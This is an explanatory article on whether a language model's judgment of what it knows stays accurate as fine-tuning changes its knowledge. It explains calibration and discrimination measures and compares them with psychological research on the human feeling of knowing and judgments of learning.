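# Can a model's sense of what it knows keep pace with learning and forgetting?

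## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and in training it learns the answers to many factual questions, though far from all of them. Self-knowledge in such a model is the ability to judge whether it can answer a given question correctly. The term does not imply experience or awareness. A model has self-knowledge to the extent that some signal from it is high for the questions it gets right and low for the questions it gets wrong. Developers use such signals to build systems that decline to answer, run a search, or pass a question to a stronger model.

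Most research on the subject has studied models that stay fixed, but developers usually keep training models that are in use, and each round of training changes which questions they can answer. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on factual questions with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Before and after the training, they also asked the model whether it could answer each question, and compared its confidence scores on questions it got right and wrong. Before the training, a randomly chosen question it answered correctly had a higher score than a randomly chosen one it got wrong about 74% of the time. Afterward, this fell to 52%, where chance is 50%. The model could answer more questions but had lost nearly all of its ability to tell which ones. This was the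 largest drop among the seven models they tested, one of which showed no drop.

### Answering a question and judging whether one can

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Changing all of them takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use low-rank adapters (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). They freeze a large weight matrix W and train only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds about 65,000. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, a researcher can remove it, or train one adapter on facts and another on judgments, as Fu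 and colleagues do.

A language model has no list of known facts that it could consult. Writing about human memory in 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens separated an object level, where remembering happens, from a meta level, which represents the object level. They called the flow of information up to the meta level monitoring and the flow of instructions back down control. For a language model, "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" is an object-level question, and "Can you answer that question correctly?" is a meta-level one. The same weights produce both answers, but how much information flows from the object level to the meta level is an open question. A model could answer "yes" only because the question names a famous novel and models usually get famous novels right.

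Let Y(q) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let J(q) be the model's judgment, between 0 and 1, of whether its answer is correct. When an update changes Y for some questions, self-knowledge keeps pace if J moves on the same questions and in the same direction.

### Ways of reading a model's confidence

Researchers have several ways to get J. The one that needs the least extra computation uses the probabilities that a model already computes as it writes. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each a probability. For an answer of L tokens, the average log-probability is (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it), and a higher value counts as more confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested this score on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On trivia questions, the score was higher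 for a right answer than for a wrong one between 76% and 85% of the time. Cacioli acknowledges that the score measures fluency. If the model could phrase a right answer in five equally good ways, the probability is split among them, so the answer scores low even though it is right.

One can also ask. Fu and colleagues put the question inside a fixed yes/no prompt and read the probabilities of the two possible replies:

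J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This gives a graded score even though the reply is a single word, and a cut-off at 0.5 converts the score back into a binary judgment. The model makes this judgment before it produces an answer, so it is the closest equivalent to what psychologists call a person's feeling of knowing.

The modern practice of asking a model whether it knows something goes back largely to work at the AI company Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) developed two versions. For P(True), the model proposes an answer, then gets it back and labels it true or false. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model sees only the question. The team added a small extra output to the network, sampled thirty answers to each training question, and trained the network to predict what share of them would be correct.

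Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its reply, such as "90% sure". Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but the numbers are crude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as mostly overconfident when they put their confidence into words. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which more than 75% of replies on a scale of 0 to 100 landed on just three values, while a scale of 0 to 20 gave a more informative signal.

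Another approach measures a model's confidence by how consistently it answers, rather than by what it reports about itself. A researcher draws several answers to the same question and takes the share that agree as the confidence. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) use a second model to group answers that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one answer. The weakness of this approach is that a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

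Finally, probes are small classifiers that learn to predict from the network's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Researchers train them on a record of the model's right and wrong answers, which is out of date once the model is updated.

These measures of confidence can give different results for the same model. Its token probabilities can be sensible while the percentages it states are absurd, so a finding that "confidence" failed to follow an update strictly applies only to the measure used.

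### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other, and each has its own measures.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

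ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of all answers. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The figures of 74 and 52 in 100 for Qwen2.5-3B were AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.52.

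Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show how far calibration and discrimination can differ. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, with 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A is better calibrated, with an ECE of zero against B's 0.16. But A's AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, while B's is a perfect 1. B is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check. It also has a slightly better Brier score, which combines the two properties, at 0.074 against 0.090.

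When judgments come as plain yes or no, researchers often use d′ (d-prime), which comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the detection of faint sounds and lights. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said "yes, I know". The false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions to which it said the same. Then

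d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judgments carry no information, a d′ around 1 is moderate, and 2.5 is close to perfect. Fu and colleagues describe the same errors in other words. An illusion is a "yes" on a question the model gets wrong, so the illusion rate equals the false alarm rate. An omission is a "no" on a question it gets right, so the omission rate is one minus the hit rate.

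d′ largely cancels out a model's general readiness to say yes. When a model says yes more freely, both rates rise together and the difference between the two z values doesn't change. This holds exactly only if confidence follows bell curves of equal width for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. For token probabilities, Cacioli found width ratios from 0.78 to 1.18 across the four models, where 1 would mean equal, so d′ corrects for bias well but imperfectly. Psychologists have a more refined measure, meta-d′, which accounts for the difficulty of the task, but it requires a choice between two options, which open questions don't offer.

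### An update in numbers

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It says "I know" to 72 of those 80 and to 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. An update then teaches the model four facts it had said it didn't know and erases four it had correctly claimed to know, but the model still says "I know" to the same 84 questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, says "I know" | 72 | 68 |
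| Right, says "I don't know" | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong, says "I know" | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong, says "I don't know" | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| False alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.19 |

Accuracy is unchanged, and the model claims to know 84 answers both before and after the update, so the gap between its overall confidence and its accuracy is unchanged too. But d′ has fallen by about four fifths because of changes on eight questions out of a hundred. Most of the drop comes from the false alarm rate, because there are only 20 wrong answers and the four new illusions make up a fifth of them. A developer who checked only accuracy and overall confidence would conclude that the update had done no harm.

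The eight questions form what Wang and colleagues call a contrast set, the questions that one version of a model answers correctly and another answers wrongly. Every judgment on these eight was right before the update and wrong after it. Nothing changed on the other 92. Any measure that averages over all 100 questions therefore makes the change look smaller, some measures more than others.

### Why agreement misleads

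A simpler measure is raw agreement, or how often the judgment matches the outcome. In the example, it falls from 80% to 72%, so it does reflect the update, but it can mislead when used to compare models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) tested three proprietary models from late 2025 on trivia questions. Each model gave its answer and its judgment in separate conversations, so that it could not see its answer while judging. The two "yes" columns below follow from the paper's published ratios.

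| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 84.66% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 90.71% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 81.87% | 84% | 52% | 0.95 |

Gemini ranks first and Claude last by agreement, but the order reverses by d′. Gemini answered yes to almost every question, including 88% of those it got wrong, but it got so few wrong that this lowered its agreement only slightly. If it had answered yes every time, its agreement would have equalled its accuracy, 92.68%, which is higher than its actual score. The other two models would also have scored higher by always answering yes. On an easy test, raw agreement mostly reflects a model's accuracy and how readily it answers yes.

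The d′ column also calls for caution. Gemini's false alarm rate is calculated from only the 7% of questions it got wrong, and the models differ so much in how readily they say yes that bell curves of unequal width could account for part of the gap. The difference between 0.94 and 0.95 is not meaningful. Claude's "no" is not a reliable warning despite its better d′, because it later answered 82% of the questions it had said no to correctly.

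Real models can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to Qwen2.5-3B and cut its ECE from 73.3% to 2.1%, which is close to perfect calibration, but its d′ rose only from 0.29 to 0.41. A method can lower a model's average confidence to the right level while barely improving its sense of which answers are doubtful, and that sense is what has to change when updates alter what the model knows.

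### What experiments have found since 2022

Kadavath and colleagues reported encouraging results. Their largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it was shown the lettered options. After training on trivia, its P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also responded to context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall. P(IK) transferred less consistently to other kinds of task. The trivia-trained version scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on school mathematics problems, and it was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

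Later results are not much more encouraging. Liu and colleagues describe discrimination as generally weak to moderate, with larger models tending to do better, though this trend rests on few data points. Training improves discrimination most on the kind of question used in training. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), one measure of discrimination on a broad exam-style test rose from 0.57 to 0.72 after training on that test, but only to 0.59 after training on trivia or on school mathematics.

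Knowing more also does not necessarily bring better self-knowledge. Among Cacioli's four models, confidence was least informative in the model most accurate on trivia and most informative in the least accurate one. In an earlier version of the study, the automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because the model put them in longer sentences. Regrading moved one of the models from first to third in the ranking. Grading mistakes affect every measure described here, because each depends on which answers are marked correct.

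Kadavath and colleagues raised a deeper doubt about their own results, that a model might score well by learning how hard questions are in general, without any access to what it knows in particular. Obscure questions are hard for nearly every model, so a judge that predicts wrong answers to them will seem well informed about any model.

To test this, they took two models of equal size trained on different text and looked only at the 1,476 trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, with a difference of about six percentage points.

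A second test had mixed results. They trained judges to predict each model's record, starting from either that model or the other one. The starting point made no difference for A's record (an AUROC of 0.863 either way) and a small difference for B's (0.872 against 0.846).

Updating a model creates the same problem between its old and new versions as between two different models. The question and its general difficulty stay the same, but the correct judgment about whether the model knows the answer changes. A judge that relies only on difficulty will give both versions the same score, which must be wrong for one of them on every question in the contrast set.

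## How do people judge whether they know something?

People often fail to recall a name but still feel sure that they know it. Psychologists call this judgment the feeling of knowing, and it is puzzling because people are judging an answer that they can't produce. Psychologists explain it in two main ways. On direct-access accounts, people can detect that an answer is in memory even when they can't retrieve it. On inferential accounts, they can only estimate whether they know the answer from cues, such as how familiar the question seems. The feeling should usually be right on both accounts, so researchers can't decide between them by measuring its accuracy. Experiments are more informative when they change a cue without changing what people know, or the reverse.

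### Hart's memory monitor

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the procedure that most later studies have used. Participants tried to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they couldn't recall, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then they took a multiple-choice test. People can often recognise an answer that they can't recall, so the test gives a rough measure of what is in memory. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the judgments predicted fairly accurately which answers people would recognise.

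Hart proposed that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an answer is there. He thought this would benefit people with fallible memories. They could stop searching and look up an answer if the monitor signaled that it was missing, and they needn't learn it again if the monitor signaled that it was there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compared the monitor to a computer disk's directory, where one can check that a file exists without opening it.

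The feeling of knowing is related to how long people search for an answer. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that when people came up with no answer, they had searched longer if they felt they knew it. But this would be true whether the feeling came from a monitor or an inference.

### Familiar questions

Arithmetic problems can be made familiar without teaching anyone their answers. In Reder and Ritter's *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), participants had to indicate quickly whether they knew the answer to a problem and could retrieve it, or would have to calculate it. People who had seen 25 + 39 were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen. The more often they had seen the parts of a problem, the more often they said they knew the answer, whether or not they did. In a later study, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997)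 gave people too little time to work out, and so learn, the answers to some problems. Seeing these problems repeatedly still increased people's feeling that they knew the answers.

These were snap judgments, made before any real attempt at recall. People who have tried to remember and failed have more information, and might judge differently. In 1992, Schwartz and Metcalfe tested people at that later point in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. Participants learned pairs of words, each made up of a cue and a target they would have to recall. They had already rated half of the cues for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. They also produced some of the targets themselves instead of reading them, which usually makes a word easier to remember.

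Producing the targets improved recall but had no effect on the feeling of knowing, while rating the cues raised the feeling of knowing but had no effect on recall. These results are hard to explain if people monitor the target directly, because better memory for the target should then have raised the feeling of knowing. However, in a third experiment, which used general knowledge questions, exposure to the answers beforehand also raised the judgments. Schwartz and Metcalfe saw problems with that experiment and ran a fourth to correct them.

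Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) separated the two explanations with a design from older research on interference between memories. Participants learned two lists of word pairs, and the experimenters varied what the lists had in common. Psychologists label these designs with letters. In A-B, A-D, for example, the second list pairs a cue word from the first list with a new partner. The word pairs below are only illustrations.

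| Design | First list | Second list | Times the cue appears | Times it appears with the tested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B, A-B | lamp–river | lamp–river | 2 | 2 |
| A-B, A-D | lamp–river | lamp–candle | 2 | 1 |
| A-B, C-D | lamp–river | violin–candle | 1 | 1 |

Comparing A-B, A-D with A-B, C-D tests whether the feeling of knowing follows memory for the target or familiarity of the cue. In both conditions, the participant has seen the tested answer, "candle", with its cue only once. If anything, memory should be worse in A-B, A-D, because the old answer, "river", can interfere with the new one. But the cue in A-B, A-D, "lamp", is more familiar than the cue in A-B, C-D, "violin". The feeling of knowing should therefore be higher for "lamp" if it follows cue familiarity, but not if it follows memory for the target.

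When participants could not recall an answer, they gave higher judgments of knowing it for cues that had been on both lists than for new cues. Repeating the answer words did not raise these judgments. A person in the A-B, A-D condition therefore feels more certain of knowing an answer partly because they learned a different answer to the same cue.

But familiarity alone may not have been responsible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, point out that in one of these experiments the familiar cues also led participants to produce more answers, both right and wrong. In another study, people who had just seen other cities in a US state rated themselves more likely to recognise its capital. The list of cities could have made the state seem more familiar, or it could have brought more candidate answers to mind.

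### Koriat's accessibility model

In the psychologist Asher Koriat's accessibility model, people can judge whether an answer is in memory only by trying to retrieve it and going by what comes to mind. Even a failed attempt turns up fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or a sense that the word is pleasant. The more fragments there are, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly tell which fragments are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

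Koriat argued that the usual procedure couldn't test this, because it mixed up what the participant knew with what the experimenter knew. Suppose the experimenter asks for the name of the small principality between France and Spain. If the participant says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If they say "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks for a feeling of knowing, which reveals that the answer was wrong. Earlier studies of partial recall had also made participants guess every letter of a forgotten item and then counted only the correct ones, so they couldn't show whether wrong letters matter.

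In his first experiment, 30 students at the University of Haifa saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of a distracting task, they reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason not to guess. Then, whatever they had recalled, they rated from 0 to 100 their chance of picking out the string from eight alternatives.

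The ratings rose with the number of letters reported, from 18 for no letters to 21, 40, 64 and 88 for one, two, three and four. To separate the effects of correct and wrong letters, Koriat compared trials that had the same number of one kind and differed in the other. Ratings were higher with more correct letters in all 20 comparisons that varied correct letters, and with more wrong letters in 19 of the 20 that varied wrong ones. Recognition, however, mostly fell as the number of wrong letters rose. On two trials, participants reported four wrong letters that made up the whole string from the trial before, and gave an average rating of 90.

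The ratings still predicted recognition. Koriat measured this with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of two sets of scores. If P pairs of items are in the same order on both and Q pairs are in opposite orders, then

gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The average gamma between the ratings and recognition was 0.55, which corresponds to the same order in about 78% of such pairs. How can a judgment that counts right and wrong letters alike do so well? One reason is that 89% of the letters people reported were correct. Another is that wrong letters tended to replace correct ones. Let T be the number of letters reported, C the correct ones and W the wrong ones, so that T = C + W. Then

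Cov(T, W) = Var(W) + Cov(C, W)

In this experiment the variance of W was 0.33, and the correlation of −0.51 between C and W implies a covariance of about −0.30, which nearly cancels the variance. On average, a trial with one more wrong letter had about 0.9 fewer correct letters, so the total barely changed. Koriat found a correlation of 0.00 between T and W, compared with 0.83 between T and C. A person who counts all the letters is therefore in effect counting the correct ones.

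People's feeling of knowing predicted recognition no better than the number of letters did, although it should have if they also had direct access to the target. Among the 27 participants for whom Koriat could compute both, gamma was 0.58 for the number of letters and 0.51 for the feeling of knowing. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and Narens, observers each watched someone try to recall answers and then predicted which ones that person would recognise. The observers did better than chance, but the people themselves did better still. Koriat attributes this advantage to the clues that had come to people's own minds, which the observers lacked.

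People had some sense of whether their letters were right. When they reported four, their average rating was 89 if all four were correct and 82 if some weren't. They may have judged by how easily the letters came to mind. In a second experiment, 24 students memorised strings of five letters, and Koriat timed how quickly they began to answer. They began sooner when their reports were correct, and for the same number of letters, they gave slightly higher ratings to faster reports, 43 against 39.

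The evidence for the model is better on what produces the feeling than on what makes it accurate. In a third experiment, 24 students learned Hebrew translations for 48 invented words. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or something bad, or abstain. The average rating was 50 when they chose the right category, 47 when they chose the wrong one and 35 when they abstained, so ratings depended far more on having an impression than on whether it was correct. But these ratings hardly predicted recognition. Participants recognised 61% of the translations they had rated above their own median and 57% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Letter strings also give people little else to judge by, whereas with real-world knowledge, as Koriat acknowledged, people can reason about what has come to mind and reject an answer as implausible.

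### Questions that bring wrong answers to mind

If the feeling of knowing is accurate because most of what comes to mind is right, it should fail on questions where most of what comes to mind is wrong. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia quickly think of Sydney. The more strongly Sydney comes to mind, the more misleading the feeling is.

The idea that questions differ in this way came from research on the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a word seems about to come to mind. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 62 word definitions to 56 people and found that some definitions tended to produce the state across participants. The definitions differed separately in how well they elicited the right word and in how strong an initial feeling of knowing they evoked. Definitions that contained redundant information, or that roughly fitted several other words, tended to inflate that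 feeling.

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested the prediction with 36 psychology students and 95 general knowledge questions, deliberately including many deceptive ones. He scored each question on accessibility, the share of participants who gave any answer, right or wrong, and on output-bound accuracy, the share of those answers that were correct. If 80 of 100 people answer a question and 8 of them are right, its accessibility is 80% and its output-bound accuracy is 10%. If only 10 people answer an obscure question and 8 of them are right, the figures are 10% and 80%. Eight people know the answer in each case, but the model predicts a much stronger feeling of knowing for the first question.

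The feeling of knowing did rise with accessibility, regardless of whether people recognised the answer. How well it predicted recognition depended on output-bound accuracy. When a question mostly evoked correct answers, a stronger feeling went with better recognition. For questions that mostly evoked wrong answers, people who felt surer were no more likely to recognise the correct one, and sometimes less likely. Koriat had found the same reversal in 1976, when he asked English speakers to guess the meanings of words in unrelated languages. Their confidence predicted correct guesses on words that most people got right, but wrong guesses on words that most people got wrong.

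A monitor with direct access could make an occasional error, but it would produce this pattern only if it failed selectively on deceptive questions. The accessibility model predicts the pattern. However, the experiment assumes that the answers some participants gave to a question indicate what fragments came to mind for others who gave none.

### How familiarity and accessibility combine

Koriat and Levy-Sadot argued that familiarity and accessibility are separate cues that both contribute to people's judgments of what they know, and that they work in sequence. Familiarity acts first and influences whether a person searches memory. If the question seems unfamiliar, the person gives up early, so the number of clues a search would have turned up makes little difference. If it seems familiar, the person searches, and what comes to mind then strengthens or weakens the initial feeling.

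In one of their examples, Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Even those who gave no answer had an unduly strong feeling of knowing. Yale is a famous name, so people search their memory, and the names of US states come easily to mind.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested the idea with general knowledge questions that varied independently in how familiar their terms were and how much information they brought to mind (accessibility). Greater familiarity and accessibility both raised the feeling of knowing, and accessibility mattered mostly when familiarity was high, as the sequence predicts. The pattern appeared again when participants delayed their judgments, but not when they judged immediately. This supports a sequence in which a search takes time to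 affect the feeling, although the immediate results also led Koriat and Levy-Sadot to distinguish two variants of the accessibility cue.

The difference in timing helps reconcile the earlier experiments. Reder and Ritter asked for very quick judgments, when familiarity would have the most influence. Koriat's participants made their judgments after searching their memories and reporting what they found. His experiments also could hardly have detected an effect of familiarity, because his letter strings had no separate cue that could be more or less familiar.

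### Misleading ease of retrieval

Ease of retrieval can mislead even when the answer that comes to mind is correct. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, looked for tasks on which quick retrieval goes with worse recall later. They asked participants to predict their future recall, which is a different judgment from the feeling of knowing, but the cue they studied, ease of retrieval, contributes to that feeling too.

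In the first experiment by Benjamin and colleagues, 79 students answered 20 trivia questions and pressed a key as soon as they had an answer. They then estimated the chance that they could write the answer down again about 20 minutes later, on a blank page, without seeing the question. The researchers divided each person's answers into four groups by speed, with average times from 2.8 seconds for the fastest to 10 seconds for the slowest. Students gave their highest predictions for the fastest answers and their lowest for the slowest, but they actually recalled more of the slower answers.

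Their explanation is that the two tasks draw on different kinds of memory. How quickly someone answers a trivia question reflects factual knowledge. Listing the answers later depends on remembering giving them, and a long search makes that episode more memorable. A student who takes ten seconds to come up with a name has more to remember about answering than one who knows it at once.

A second pair of experiments, with 103 students in all, removed the difference between the tasks. The students studied lists of 13 words, recalled each list immediately, and predicted which of the recalled words they would recall again at the end. People tend to recall the last words on a list first, while these are still in short-term memory, but they soon fade.

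| Order of recall | Predicted later recall | Actual later recall |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 53% | 62% |
| Third quarter | 51% | 62% |
| Last quarter | 42% | 60% |

Participants didn't expect to recall the first words they produced less well than the others, and they wrongly expected this of the last words. Averages like these can make the predictions look more backward than they were. Across individual items, the gamma correlation between prediction and later recall was −0.18 for the word lists, a modest negative relation. For the trivia answers it was −0.04, close enough to zero that the predictions were uninformative rather than reliably backward.

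Some people seem to allow for the problem. In a third experiment, participants studied short lists of five word pairs and took a test on one pair after each list. They recalled the fifth pair best at first and worst on the final test. Only the half of participants with poorer immediate recall gave inflated predictions of how well they would later recall this pair. Benjamin and colleagues took this as a sign that better learners understand how temporary the pair's early advantage is, though they couldn't tell whether good judgment improves memory, good memory improves judgment, or some general ability produces both.

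### When a cue is valid

People can judge what they know with some accuracy even if, as the evidence suggests, they lack direct access to it. Koriat (2008) describes the cues behind such judgments as having some validity. People usually meet the terms of a question more often in subjects they know about, and something they have learned is more likely to bring right fragments to mind than wrong ones. In *Recalled aspects of original encoding strategies influence episodic feelings of knowing*, participants formed mental images to link pairs of unrelated words, and some pairs came up three times instead of once. Repetition made them more likely to remember the image later, and remembering it strongly raised their feeling of knowing the missing word. When the researchers controlled statistically for memory of the image, the feeling predicted recognition less well, so some of its accuracy had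 come from that cue.

The feeling's apparent accuracy also depends on the questions. As Koriat notes, if every question is easy, small differences in what comes to mind will do little to predict which answers a person will recognise. Adding questions that almost nobody could answer, such as the maiden name of Columbus's grandmother, will sharply raise the correlation between feeling and recognition, even though nobody has become better at judging their own memory. A high correlation on a mixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence that people can judge questions of intermediate difficulty.

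A cue can lose its validity in two ways. It can change while knowledge stays the same, which tends to produce illusions of knowing. Reder and Ritter's participants, for example, saw the parts of a problem without learning the answer. If exposure made every question more familiar by the same amount, people would become overconfident but could still tell their better-known answers from the others. If it made only some questions more familiar, they would also get worse at telling them apart. Knowledge can also change while the cue stays the same, which tends to produce omissions. Schwartz and Metcalfe's participants remembered more of the targets when they produced them themselves, but their judgments didn't rise. Inference from a cue is accurate only while the cue is stronger for answers the person has than for ones they lack.

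## How well do people's judgments follow their own learning and forgetting?

The feeling of knowing concerns what is in memory now. A judgment of learning is a prediction, made during or after study, of whether one will remember something later. Students rely on these predictions when they decide they know a chapter well enough to move on. The predictions can also go wrong because more study or forgetting may change the memory before the test. In most experiments, participants study pairs of words and rate, from 0 to 100%, their chance of recalling the second word of each pair when they see only the first. They then take that test.

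### What people base their predictions on

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that people infer how strong a new memory is rather than sensing it directly, so their predictions may not rise to match everything that strengthens it. He described three kinds of cue that they use. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as how closely the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how many times a person has seen the pair. Mnemonic cues are internal signs of learning, such as how easily the answer comes to mind. Koriat proposed that people mostly compare the items in a list with one another. This would lead them to give plenty of weight to intrinsic cues, which differ between items, and too little to extrinsic cues, which often affect the whole list.

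In his first experiment, 16 students studied the same 50 word pairs twice and took a test each time. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points from the first test to the second, but their predictions rose by only 16. Students didn't underrate the effect of difficulty, however. Across all 32 students in the experiment, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and predictions were 35 points higher.

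An experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan (1997), which Koriat describes, set the two kinds of cue against each other. Participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled each one twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times. They predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated ones better. The extra practice had improved their memory of the unrelated pairs without making the words look any more related.

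People also overlook how they studied when they predict what they will remember immediately after study. Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning...*, report that these predictions didn't reflect the effects of forming a mental image of a pair instead of repeating it by rote, or of spreading repetitions out instead of massing them together. Predictions made after a delay reflected both.

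### Waiting before judging

Nelson and Dunlosky had reported in 1991 that people generally judge their learning more accurately after a delay. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* replicated the effect and found that judgments made several minutes after study almost perfectly separated the word pairs participants would recall from those they wouldn't. The benefit disappears if participants see the whole pair, rather than only its first word, when making the judgment.

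Nelson and Dunlosky proposed that immediate judgments are based on the wrong information. Just after study, the answer is still in short-term memory and comes to mind easily, whether or not it will last. A few minutes later, the person has to retrieve it from long-term memory, as on the test, and so finds out whether they can.

According to *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, immediate ratings cluster in the middle of the scale, whereas more than half of delayed ratings fall at its ends. The improvement with delay might therefore be an artifact of how people use the scale, but people who have just found out whether they can retrieve an answer have good reason to use the ends.

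Thiede and Dunlosky also found the effect in four experiments that included recognition tests, reported in *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, though judgments predicted recognition less accurately than recall. But in *Metamemory Cues and Monitoring Accuracy*, which used lists of items grouped into categories, a delay of at least 30 seconds helped only when the experimenters asked what participants knew at that moment, not when they asked for a prediction.

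Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, offered a different account of why delayed judgments are so accurate. Participants in the original study reported that they had silently tried to recall the answers, and recalling something makes it easier to recall again. If a person who studied "ocean–tree" sees "ocean" ten minutes later and thinks of "tree", they give the pair a high rating and have also just practised it. If nothing comes to mind, they give a low rating and get no practice. Judging would then widen the difference in later recall that the ratings are supposed to predict.

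Experimenters can test this by briefly showing every complete pair again soon after its judgment, which gives people the practice they had missed on forgotten pairs. In one experiment with 72 students, this eliminated the benefit of judging from the first word alone. Without the second showing, gamma was 0.72 for judgments from the first word and 0.43 for delayed judgments of the whole pair. With the second showing, gamma was 0.39 and 0.46, respectively.

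Practice after the judgment therefore matters a lot. The judgments may still have been accurate when people made them, despite the drop from 0.72 to 0.39. Showing people a pair they have forgotten teaches it to them again, so a low rating that was correct becomes outdated.

It is also uncertain how much practice a delayed judgment provides. Tekin and Roediger (2021), in *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention*, describe the evidence that such judgments improve memory as mixed. One possible reason is that people sometimes judge without fully trying to retrieve the answer. According to the meta-analysis *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, immediate judgments can affect memory too. Neither kind of judgment is therefore certain to leave memory unchanged. The two explanations are also compatible, because a retrieval attempt can both inform people about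 their memory and strengthen it.

### Judging with the answer in view

People usually study with the answer in front of them, so they can end up judging how well it fits the question instead of whether the question will bring it to mind. Koriat and Bjork (2005) called this problem foresight bias. Someone who sees "cat–kitten" can tell at once that the words are related, and may feel sure of remembering the pair. But on the test they see only "cat", which is at least as likely to make them think of "dog".

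In one of Koriat and Bjork's experiments, participants predicted they would recall 52% of the pairs two days later, but they recalled 21%. Foresight bias probably explains only part of this gap. In several experiments by Koriat, Limor Sheffer and Hilit Ma'ayan (2002), participants took the test in the same session. Their first predictions averaged 56%, and they recalled 53%. Unless the lists were very different, much of the 31-point gap must come from forgetting over the two days.

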